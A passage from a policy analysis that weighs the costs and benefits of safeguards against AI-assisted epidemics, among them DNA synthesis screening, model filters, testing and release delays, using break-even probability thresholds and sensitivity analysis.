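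On the high forecast, testing passes for all three events, filters for two and screening for one. On the middle forecast, testing passes for two, and filters and screening pass only for the average epidemic. On the low forecast, nothing passes, though screening comes close for the average epidemic, at 0.17% against a threshold of 0.20%. Screening also prevents some accidents, which the 0.17% leaves out, and including them would probably be enough for it to pass. The long delay fails for every event on all three forecasts.

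Screening against the average epidemic works out as follows:

1. The deaths cost 2.5 million × $2 million = $5 trillion. Lost output adds $1.4 trillion, so L is $6.4 trillion.
2. The measure costs $4.5 billion a year, so the loss ratio is $6.4 trillion ÷ $4.5 billion, or about 1,400.
3. Screening removes 35% of the probability, so rL is 35% of $6.4 trillion, or $2.24 trillion.
4. The threshold is $4.5 billion ÷ $2.24 trillion = 0.20% a year, or one epidemic in 500 years.
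5. The middle forecast is 0.6%. At that probability, screening prevents an expected loss of $13.4 billion a year, about $3 for every $1 it costs.

The same steps for the long delay against a COVID-sized pandemic give a very different answer:

1. L is $38 trillion.
2. The delay costs $30 billion in biomedical research and about $57 billion elsewhere, which rounds to $90 billion. The loss ratio is about 420.
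3. The delay removes 50% of the probability that AI adds, so rL is $19 trillion.
4. The threshold is $90 billion ÷ $19 trillion = 0.47% a year, or one such pandemic in about 210 years.
5. The middle forecast is 2.5% of 0.5%, or 0.0125%, which is one such pandemic in 8,000 years. The delay would prevent an expected loss of about $2.4 billion a year.

Shortening the delay would not help much, because its cost and its protection shrink in proportion. A higher forecast would not justify the delay either, since even the mean of about 2.3 percentage points in Righetti's scenario is below the 2.8% needed against the average epidemic.

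Whether a filter passes can depend on its design. Without trusted access, the broad filter costs about $24 billion a year, and its threshold for the average epidemic rises from 0.12% to 1.1%, which is above even the high forecast. Keeping weights private costs about $3 billion a year. If it also removes 35% of the added risk, its threshold is 0.13%, close to the 0.12% for the filter with trusted access.

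Filters also pass the threshold test under the more cautious forecast that Parry and colleagues collected, in which AI adds 0.4 percentage points a year if 25% of novices succeed with its help. That increase is about three times the filters' threshold.

### Jones's case for spending 1% of GDP

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this kind of calculation to human extinction, starting with COVID-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade or two is at least that large, so Jones, a Stanford economist, argues that a similar effort may be worthwhile.

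If we value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5% to 10% of income a year, not accounting for how effective the spending is.

In Jones's model, society divides its income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years in the main version. Spending anything at all is worthwhile only if

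ξ × T × W > 1.

ξ is the share of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years of spending. W is the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk, measured in years of income. In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction is 1%, and spending can remove half of it. A life is worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting, so W is 0.5% of 120, or 0.6. With ξ at 0.5 and T at 10, the left side is 3, and the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year.

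Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In 33.1% it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones placed no value on future generations in these simulations. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026), over three times the cost assumed here for the long delay.

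Jones acknowledges that the COVID-19 comparison is loose, since the pandemic was fairly short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. People also chose much of the cutback themselves, in response to a disease that was already spreading. Their behavior shows that they will accept large losses to avoid a visible danger, but it is weaker evidence of what they would pay every year to prevent an uncertain one.

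The result does not carry over to epidemics like those in the table. A 1% risk of extinction over ten years equals 8 million expected deaths a year worldwide. Righetti's scenario adds a mean of about 50,000 deaths a year, 1/160 as many. At that lower risk, the left side of Jones's condition falls from 3 to about 0.02, and optimal spending in the model is zero.

That zero does not carry over either, because it depends on how much risk each dollar removes. In Jones's main case, spending 1% of GDP every year for ten years removes only about 7% of the removable risk. Screening might remove 35% of the risk from deliberate attacks for less than a fiftieth of that yearly cost. Jones's model is therefore poor evidence against cheap, targeted safeguards. It could support a long delay only for someone who thinks AI-enabled biology carries a real risk of extinction, and only if the delay would reduce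 that risk.

### RAND's break-even study of AI safety research

RAND's break-even study of March 2026 considers a $10 billion national program of AI safety research. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a page for public debate on the proposal, describes the study as testing whether the investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. The study uses the same approach as the table, but the program covers the trustworthiness of AI in general. The program could break even by preventing losses unrelated to biology, so a favorable result would not show that biological safeguards are worth their cost.

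The same calculation for biology alone needs one change. If the $10 billion is spent only once, the break-even probability covers all the years in which the research remains useful. Suppose the research prevents 10% of the epidemic risk that AI adds. For an average epidemic, which would cost $6.4 trillion, the program breaks even if the total chance of an AI-enabled epidemic over those years is $10 billion ÷ (10% × $6.4 trillion), or 1.6%. At 0.5% a year, the chance reaches that level in about three years. The 10% is only an illustration, and nobody can know the real figure before the research is done.

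### An insurance premium against bioterrorism

Kaufmann and colleagues dealt with biological attacks directly in 1997. They treated preparedness as a form of insurance and calculated the "actuarially fair premium", the most that a government should pay each year if costs and benefits are to balance:

premium = reduction in the probability of an attack × avoidable loss.

This premium is the benefit side of the action threshold. For illustration, they assumed a 1% yearly chance of an attack, and they defined the avoidable loss as what preventive treatment after the attack would save. The table shows their higher estimates of the premium for anthrax, in millions of dollars a year.

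| Treatment starts | Chance of attack cut from 1% to 0.1% | Cut to 0.01% | Cut to 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the attack | 201.3 | 221.5 | 223.5 |
| Three days after | 76.0 | 83.6 | 84.4 |
| Six days after | 9.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 |

The lowest estimate from Kaufmann and colleagues is $3.2 million. A faster response raises the premium far more than a further cut in the probability does, and they conclude that most of the budget should go to rapid response, including laboratories, drug stockpiles and local planning.

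The formula undervalues prevention, however. Preventing an attack avoids the whole loss, including the part that treatment could not have avoided. With no effective treatment, cutting the chance of a $26.2 billion anthrax attack from 1% to 0.1% is worth about $236 million a year. In the table, the value of the same cut falls to $9.1 million when treatment starts on the sixth day. The value should rise as treatment is delayed, because preventing an attack matters more when the response is slow.

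When the whole loss is used in place of the avoidable loss, the rule also applies to contagious agents. The dollar figures do not, because they describe an attack on 100,000 people with a noncontagious agent and value deaths at lost earnings. There may also be no stockpiled drug for a new virus. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the fair premium is a lower bound, since people will usually pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster.

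Insurers already make estimates of this kind for terrorism. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required them to price hypothetical attacks and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. These prices would still depend on forecasts of p, but they would give governments a regular set of estimates to compare.

### Why passing is not the same as being the best use of money

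A measure that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but another use of the same money might prevent more harm. The table compares the four measures against the average epidemic, using the middle forecast.

| Measure | Cost per year | Expected loss prevented per year | Benefit per $1 | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | $0.2 billion | $1.6 billion | $8.0 | $1.4 billion |
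| Filters | $2.7 billion | $11.2 billion | $4.1 | $8.5 billion |
| Screening | $4.5 billion | $13.4 billion | $3.0 | $8.9 billion |
| Long delay | $90 billion | $16.0 billion | $0.2 | −$74 billion |

Testing returns the most per dollar, but screening produces the largest total gain. Governments should choose testing and filters if they have only $3 billion to spend, and add screening if they have no fixed limit. Testing's ranking is uncertain because its r is a guess. If r were 1% instead of 5%, testing would return only $1.60 per dollar.

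The benefits also overlap. If filters are already in place, they remove 35% of the 0.5 percentage points that AI adds, lowering the chance of a deliberate epidemic from 0.6% to about 0.43%. Screening then prevents $9.5 billion a year instead of $13.4 billion, and its return drops from $3.0 to $2.1 per dollar. Testing overlaps with filters even more, because one of its main uses is showing where filters are needed.

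A measure can also pass as a whole while its most expensive part fails. The broad filter costs about $21.5 billion more a year without trusted access than with it. If closing the trusted-access route removed another 5% of the risk that AI adds, the threshold for that step alone would be $21.5 billion ÷ (5% × $6.4 trillion), or 6.7% a year, far above any of the forecasts. Kaufmann and colleagues' premiums follow the same pattern. Cutting the chance of an anthrax attack from 1% to 0.1% is worth $201 million a year, but cutting it again to 0.01% adds only $20 million.

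Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in 2002 that when returns on computer security spending fall in this way, the best level of spending is, under broad assumptions, never more than about 37% of the expected loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to controls on AI agents. For AI-enabled epidemics, the middle forecast gives an expected loss of $32 billion a year (0.5% of $6.4 trillion), so the limit would be about $12 billion. Testing and filters together cost $2.9 billion, while the long delay costs almost three times the whole expected loss.

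The limit may not hold for synthesis screening because it depends on each extra dollar buying less protection than the one before. The benefits of screening rise faster than its coverage, so the last few sellers to comply may matter more than the first few.

The strongest competitors for the money may be measures that work against epidemics of any cause. Fan and colleagues put the expected cost of natural influenza pandemics at about $500 billion a year, and the middle forecast for deliberate epidemics adds about $38 billion. A $4.5 billion program of vaccine capacity, disease surveillance or protective equipment would match screening if it cut these losses by only 2.5%. RAND, in a 2026 paper on national preparation for AI accidents, argues that resilience would be critical early in a pandemic caused by AI-enabled bioterrorism, before other responses are available. It also warns that COVID-19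 showed how hard resilience is to build.

Spending on general preparedness has benefits that the threshold for an attack leaves out. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest using the laboratories for ordinary public health work and giving stockpiled drugs to government health programs before they expire. Screening offers less in years without an attack, although it may prevent accidents. But screening can stop an epidemic from starting, while preparedness usually limits one after people have begun to die. Governments can afford both, since screening costs less than 1% of the yearly loss expected from natural pandemics.

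## How far the threshold moves when the figures change

Worldwide screening of DNA and RNA orders is worth its cost against an average epidemic because its threshold, 0.20% a year, is a third of the 0.6% middle forecast. But several of the figures behind that threshold could be wrong by more than a factor of three. Screening is a good central case for testing which ones matter, because its costs are better documented than those of the AI safeguards and it has the narrowest margin of the measures whose benefits exceed their costs.

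In the central case, screening costs $4.5 billion a year and removes 35% of the risk. An average epidemic kills 2.5 million people and costs $6.4 trillion ($5 trillion for the deaths and $1.4 trillion in lost output). The table changes one input at a time, starting with the one that moves the threshold most. The last column gives the higher threshold divided by the lower one.

| Input (central value) | Least favorable value | Threshold | Most favorable value | Threshold | Spread |
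|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per epidemic (2.5 million) | 0.4 million | 0.92% | 20 million | 0.03% | 31 |
| Value per death ($2 million) | $370,700 | 0.55% | $11 million | 0.044% | 12 |
| Losses counted (worldwide) | EU acts alone and counts only its own losses | 1.2% | Worldwide | 0.20% | 6 |
| Lost research ($2.1 billion a year) | $7.4 billion | 0.44% | $0.07 billion | 0.11% | 4 |
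| Discount rate (4%, for a permanent measure) | 6% | 0.15% | 2% | 0.04% | 4 |
| Risk reduction (35%) | 23% | 0.31% | 49% | 0.14% | 2 |
| Lost output ($1.4 trillion) | None | 0.26% | $5.1 trillion | 0.13% | 2 |

The threshold rises above 0.6% in only two of these cases: when the average toll is 0.4 million deaths, and when the EU acts alone and ignores losses abroad.

The range for deaths covers estimates of the average, because L has to be an average. Righetti's interval of 0.1 million to 10 million describes single epidemics, so it doesn't apply here. The low figure, 0.4 million, is the lowest average Righetti found after dropping epidemics with more than 100 million deaths, and the high figure, 20 million, comes from Fan and colleagues' work on influenza. The ranges for risk reduction and lost research are RAND's 90% intervals for the EU, with the research figures scaled up to the world.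 The high figure for lost output scales COVID-19's $13.8 trillion down to an epidemic of 2.5 million deaths.

The forecast is not in the table because it is compared with the threshold, not used to calculate it. Its range is wider than that of any input listed. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic with powerful AI assistance runs from 0.15% to about 13%, an 85-fold difference.

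### Why a tenfold error moves the threshold tenfold

The threshold is C/(rL). If the true cost is ten times the estimate, or if the true loss or risk reduction is a tenth of the estimate, the calculated threshold is ten times too low, whatever the values of the other inputs.

Figures that feed into L have a weaker effect, because L is a sum. If each death is valued at a tenth as much, the deaths in the central case cost $0.5 trillion instead of $5 trillion, but the lost output is still $1.4 trillion. L therefore falls from $6.4 trillion to $1.9 trillion, which raises the threshold 3.4-fold. Overestimating risk reduction can distort the threshold more than underestimating it. Raising the figure from 35% to 100% would cut the threshold by less than a factor of three, while a screening system that stopped only 3.5% of attacks would raise it tenfold.

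The discount rate has no effect on a calculation for a single year. It affects the threshold for a permanent measure if the losses grow with incomes while the cost of the measure stays the same. Glennerster and colleagues found that the yearly cost of natural pandemics falls from $712 billion to $582 billion if the rate rises from 4% to 6%, and triples if the rate falls to 2%. The thresholds in the table come from applying their method to screening. The lowest, 0.04%, is not realistic, because RAND expects the market for synthetic DNA and RNA to grow by 10% to 20% a year, and the cost of screening would grow with it. If costs and losses grow at the same pace, the discount rate has no effect on the threshold.

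### Whose lives and whose losses

The value per death has a spread of 12 because it varies so much between countries. The Business Standard's *How much has the pandemic cost?* (2022), which uses Viscusi's method, puts it at $11 million for an American and $370,700 for an Afghan. Neither figure is a sensible average for a worldwide epidemic, and the published averages are much closer together. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, recommends $2.7 million for the world in *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* (2025). Viscusi and Masterman's *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017) gives $6.4 million for high-income countries, $1.2 million and $420,000 for the two middle-income groups, and $107,000 for low-income countries. If deaths are distributed as they were in the pandemic, the average is about $1.5 million. The threshold is 0.16% with the OECD's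 figure and 0.25% with Viscusi and Masterman's, and screening passes either way.

The victims' ages could matter more. *Welfare economics of managing an epidemic* compares three ways of valuing a death from COVID-19 in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency's standard value equals 240 years of an average person's consumption (6 years for each of 40 remaining years of life). One group of economists used 51 years, because the people who died had about 14.5 years left, and another used 30. If the worldwide value of $2 million per death fell by a factor of eight, as it does from 240 years to 30, the threshold would be 0.64% and screening would narrowly fail. The OECD advises against adjusting for age because the evidence is not strong enough.

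The standard value also might not suit epidemics at all. Hammitt, in *Valuing COVID-19 Mortality Risk*, notes that it may be too high because it is based on very small risks, and because a pandemic lowers the incomes from which people would pay. It may be too low because people will pay more to avoid risks that are dreaded, catastrophic or poorly understood. An engineered virus would have all of those features, so the standard value is at least as likely to be too low here as too high.

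Changing the value per death moves the threshold for AI filters far less than the threshold for screening. Nearly all of the $2.7 billion yearly cost of filters is lost medical research, and much of the benefit of that research is longer lives. Valuing each death 5.5 times as highly therefore makes the lost research worth up to 5.5 times as much. Using $11 million per death for both the epidemic and the lost research, the threshold for filters is 0.13%, almost the same as the central 0.12%. With $370,700 it is 0.09%. An analyst who uses a high value for the epidemic's victims and a low one for patients waiting for new drugs will get a misleadingly low threshold.

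A government that acts alone and counts only its own losses faces a higher threshold. The EU has about a sixth of world output and is assumed here to have a sixth of the orders. It would pay a sixth of the worldwide cost for a thirty-sixth of the benefit, so its threshold is six times higher. A country with 1% of world output would need a 20% yearly chance of an epidemic to justify acting alone. At the middle forecast, a group of countries that counts only its own losses needs about a third of the world's orders and output to justify acting. The United States and the EU together have roughly 40%.

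If every country adopts the rule, each pays its share of the cost and gets its share of the full benefit, so the threshold returns to 0.20%. Some other measures don't need this cooperation. Glennerster and colleagues calculated that if the United States alone built extra vaccine capacity before the next pandemic, it would gain $61 billion, or $183 a person, compared with waiting. Most of the benefit would stay in the country because its own people would be vaccinated first.

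Using country-specific figures can also reverse the conclusion about whether a measure is worth its cost. *A "Ballpark" Assessment of Social Distancing Efficiency* compared the value of lives lost to COVID-19 with the economic cost of distancing in 158 countries early in the pandemic. The economic cost was larger in most of them, which the researchers took as a sign that restrictions were too strict. In the 34 countries with incomes above $20,000 a person, they could not rule out that the two were equal. The comparison is rough because it leaves out medical costs and long COVID, and because distancing itself kept deaths low in some countries.

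### Averages, typical cases and worst cases

L has to be the mean loss, but the median is often easier to find from published ranges. The size of the error from using the median instead depends on how skewed the distribution is. The table gives the screening threshold for two sets of estimates, with each death valued at $2 million and each natural epidemic assumed to last two years.

| Source of the death toll | Deaths | Threshold for screening |
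|---|---|---|
| Righetti's range, median | 1.0 million | 0.44% |
| Righetti's range, mean with nothing above 10 million | 1.7 million | 0.28% |
| Righetti's range, full mean | 2.7 million | 0.19% |
| Glennerster and colleagues' distribution, median | 0.22 million | 1.4% |
| Glennerster and colleagues' distribution, mean | 3.6 million | 0.15% |

Screening passes whichever figure from Righetti's range the analyst uses. With Glennerster and colleagues' distribution, it fails by a wide margin at the median but passes easily at the mean.

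The mean depends on where the analyst caps the worst cases. Halving the cap that Glennerster and colleagues took from the 1918 influenza lowers their expected yearly loss from $712 billion to $494 billion, which would raise a threshold by 44%. Doubling it raises the loss to $836 billion, which would lower a threshold by 15%. Removing it, so that the only limit is human extinction, more than doubles the loss and would more than halve a threshold. Nearly all of that increase comes from deaths, since lost output rises by only 5%.

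The choice of cutoff matters especially for screening. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, Righetti's averages range from 0.4 million to 1.1 million deaths. Screening passes at the top of that range but fails at the bottom, so someone who thinks an engineered virus could never kill 100 million people has a reasonable case against it.

### When several figures are wrong at once

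Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty, because all of the inputs could be wrong together. Suppose four inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 3 either way, with a 90% interval from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. If all four were wrong by that much in the same direction, the threshold would be off by a factor of 81. But the chance that four independent inputs are all in the worst 5% of their ranges is about 6 in a million.

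Independent errors partly cancel. When quantities are multiplied, their logarithms add, and independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

1. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, and its square is 1.21.
2. Four of those add up to 4.83.
3. The square root of 4.83 is 2.20.
4. Turning the logarithm back into a factor gives e^2.20, or about 9.

If each error is lognormal, the screening threshold would have a 90% interval from about 0.02% to 1.8%, with the middle forecast well inside it. That is a factor of 9 either way, in line with the one detailed simulation of screening, in which RAND's range for the benefits of an EU mandate, €300 million to €14.8 billion a year, is a factor of 7 either way.

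If the four errors tend to push the threshold the same way, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the combined factor is about 32, compared with 9 if they are independent. The factor is smaller when errors tend to push in opposite directions. With two inputs, it falls from 4.7 for independent errors to 3 for errors with a correlation of −0.5.

Errors in estimating the cost of COVID-19 deaths can offset each other. The Business Standard put the cost at $38 trillion using 5.6 million reported deaths, and at $114 trillion using an estimated 17 million actual deaths. Both figures assume an average of about $6.8 million per death. The average for excess deaths is $2 million, which allows for the many uncounted deaths in poorer countries. At that value, 17 million deaths cost $34 trillion, slightly less than the original $38 trillion, so correcting only the death count would have made the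 estimate much worse.

A correlation between p and L is more worrying. An AI system that helped people discover new viruses would make an attack both more likely and more deadly. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.2% and the loss is $2 trillion. In the other, the chance is 1% and the loss is $10 trillion. Multiplying the average chance by the average loss gives $36 billion a year, but the true expected loss is $52 billion. Most such calculations, including the central case here, multiply separate averages, so they understate the loss when p and L rise together. They could instead overstate it if AI mainly helped amateurs who chose whichever virus was easiest to make.

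### Where the decision flips

A measure's benefit per dollar is also its margin for error. Screening prevents $3 of losses for every $1 it costs, so the estimates can be too optimistic by a combined factor of 3 before it costs more than it prevents. The next table uses the middle forecast to show how far each input can fall before a measure reaches that point. The last column gives the chance that the measure costs more than it prevents if the combined error is a factor of 9 in either direction.

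| Measure | Benefit per $1 | Fails if the average epidemic kills fewer than | Fails if it removes less than | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | $8.0 | 190,000 | 0.6% of the risk | 6% |
| Filters with trusted access | $4.1 | 450,000 | 8% | 15% |
| Withholding weights | $3.7 | 520,000 | 9% | 16% |
| Screening | $3.0 | 680,000 | 12% | 21% |

Testing is the safest choice, although nobody has measured how much risk it removes. Withholding weights would fail if attackers could do nearly as well with models that are already public. The length of the developer's lead matters less, because a shorter lead reduces both the cost and the protection.

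A one-in-five chance that screening fails is not a reason to reject it, because failure loses at most $4.5 billion a year, while success can gain many times that.

Holding back each new leading model for six months is the opposite case. It costs $90 billion a year and prevents $16 billion, so it needs a benefit 5.6 times as large. Most single changes are not enough:

- Perfect protection during the delay would double the benefit to $32 billion.
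- Valuing every death at the American $11 million would raise it to $72 billion, but would also raise the value of the medical research lost.
- Using the mean of Righetti's forecast would raise it to about $74 billion.
- The average epidemic would have to kill about 16 million people, nearly three-quarters of COVID-19's excess deaths, for the delay to pay for itself.

The delay does pass in one published scenario. Righetti estimates that expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year if AI also helped people discover new viruses, with a 90% interval of 3,000 to 984,000. If that range is lognormal, the mean is about 240,000 deaths a year, and AI accounts for about 230,000 of them. Valued at $2 million each, the AI-related deaths cost $460 billion a year, so a delay that halved the risk would prevent $230 billion in annual losses. It would still prevent about $150 billion if filters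 were already in place. With medians instead of means, the delay would prevent only $48 billion and would fail.

The case for withholding whole models therefore requires evidence that a model can help find new dangerous viruses, not just evidence of general progress in biology. It also requires that no other developer is about to release a model with the same ability.

### Do ranges this wide still help anyone choose?

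Some critics think probabilities this uncertain should not guide policy at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-developed version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can justify a probability with a record of similar events, a reliable theory, or personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction caused by AI has no similar events and no theory to draw on, so only judgment is left. In one large tournament, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low one from the forecasting specialists.

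They argue that good track records would not solve the problem, because scoring rules can barely detect exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probabilities, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. With the most common scoring rules, it would take at least 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better. They also argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open models, on the basis of guesses that reasonable people can reject.

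The essay is about extinction, and its argument applies only partly to epidemics. The long record of natural epidemics helps in estimating L, though an engineered virus might behave differently. But there is no record of a deliberate release that caused a pandemic, so the objection is a strong one against estimates of p. Waiting for evidence would not help much. If the true yearly chance is 0.6%, there is a 55% chance of a century without such an epidemic. If it is 0.06%, the chance is 94%. A century without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, yet screening passes the test only at the higher one.

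Greater uncertainty about the inputs also strengthens the case for acting, even if the middle estimate stays the same. If a measure's benefit is uncertain by a factor of 9 either way, its mean is about 2.4 times its median. Critics can fairly object that knowing less about a threat should not count as evidence of danger.

The best reply is that a government can't avoid using a probability. If it declines to require screening because the forecasts are unreliable, it is acting as though the chance of an epidemic is below 0.20%, and nobody has shown that either. One reader commented on the essay that forecasts too unreliable to justify restrictions are also too unreliable to show that restrictions are unnecessary. Terrorism analysts have argued about this for years. According to Righetti, experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. The usual advice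 in that field is to keep the model simple, draw on a range of experts and discuss the evidence in words as well as numbers.

The reply is persuasive when the whole range of forecasts is on one side of the threshold. The threshold for the six-month delay is a probability of 2.8% a year, and the forecasts of AI's added risk used here run from 0.02% to 0.95%. Those forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 50, but all of them fall below the threshold. The critics have a stronger case on filters and screening, whose thresholds fall inside the range of forecasts.

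Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible, and a few biological safeguards come close to meeting that test. By RAND's figures, screening in the EU would prevent an average of €1.8 billion a year in losses from laboratory accidents, nearly three times its cost, even if nobody attempted an attack. But that estimate depends on the same high forecast as the rest of RAND's study.

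Vaccine capacity meets the test more clearly. Glennerster and colleagues propose spending $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year after that, so that the world could vaccinate 70% of its people within six months of a new pandemic. Without relying on any assumption about what AI can do, they estimate a gain of $504 billion over waiting until a pandemic begins. The program would still be worthwhile if deaths were given no monetary value, and it would stop being worthwhile only if pandemics were 20 times rarer than they estimate.

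### What to measure first

When independent errors combine, the largest one dominates. If one input is uncertain by a factor of 10 and three others by a factor of 2, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 13. Eliminating one of the smaller uncertainties lowers it only to 12, but narrowing the largest from a factor of 10 to about 3 lowers it to 5.

The increase in probability due to AI is the most valuable figure to narrow, because its range is so wide and experiments can measure part of it. If AI adds only 0.02 percentage points a year, filters would cost $2.7 billion a year and prevent about $0.45 billion in losses, for a net cost of about $2.25 billion. A laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success would cost about $13 million. If the trial had only a one-in-ten chance of showing that the filters were unnecessary, the expected saving in the first year would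 be about $225 million. The trial could also show that the risk is higher than expected and that a stricter filter is worth its cost.

For the AI safeguards, lost research has the next largest effect on the threshold. The estimated loss from a broad filter with trusted access ranges from $0.3 billion to $12 billion a year, which moves the threshold from 0.03% to 0.55%, a factor of about 20. Developers could measure some of this loss directly by giving a random half of their approved laboratories the unfiltered model and comparing how quickly the two groups finish similar projects.

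The most useful measurement for screening is the share of dangerous orders that sellers catch. Regulators could place test orders with a random sample of companies, including foreign ones, and count how many orders the companies stop. The result would matter most if it were close to 12%, the point at which screening fails.

It would be harder to improve the decision by studying the average death toll. The average depends on epidemics larger than any on record, and no experiment can safely show how deadly an engineered virus would be. The value assigned to each death is partly an ethical choice, so more data would not settle it.
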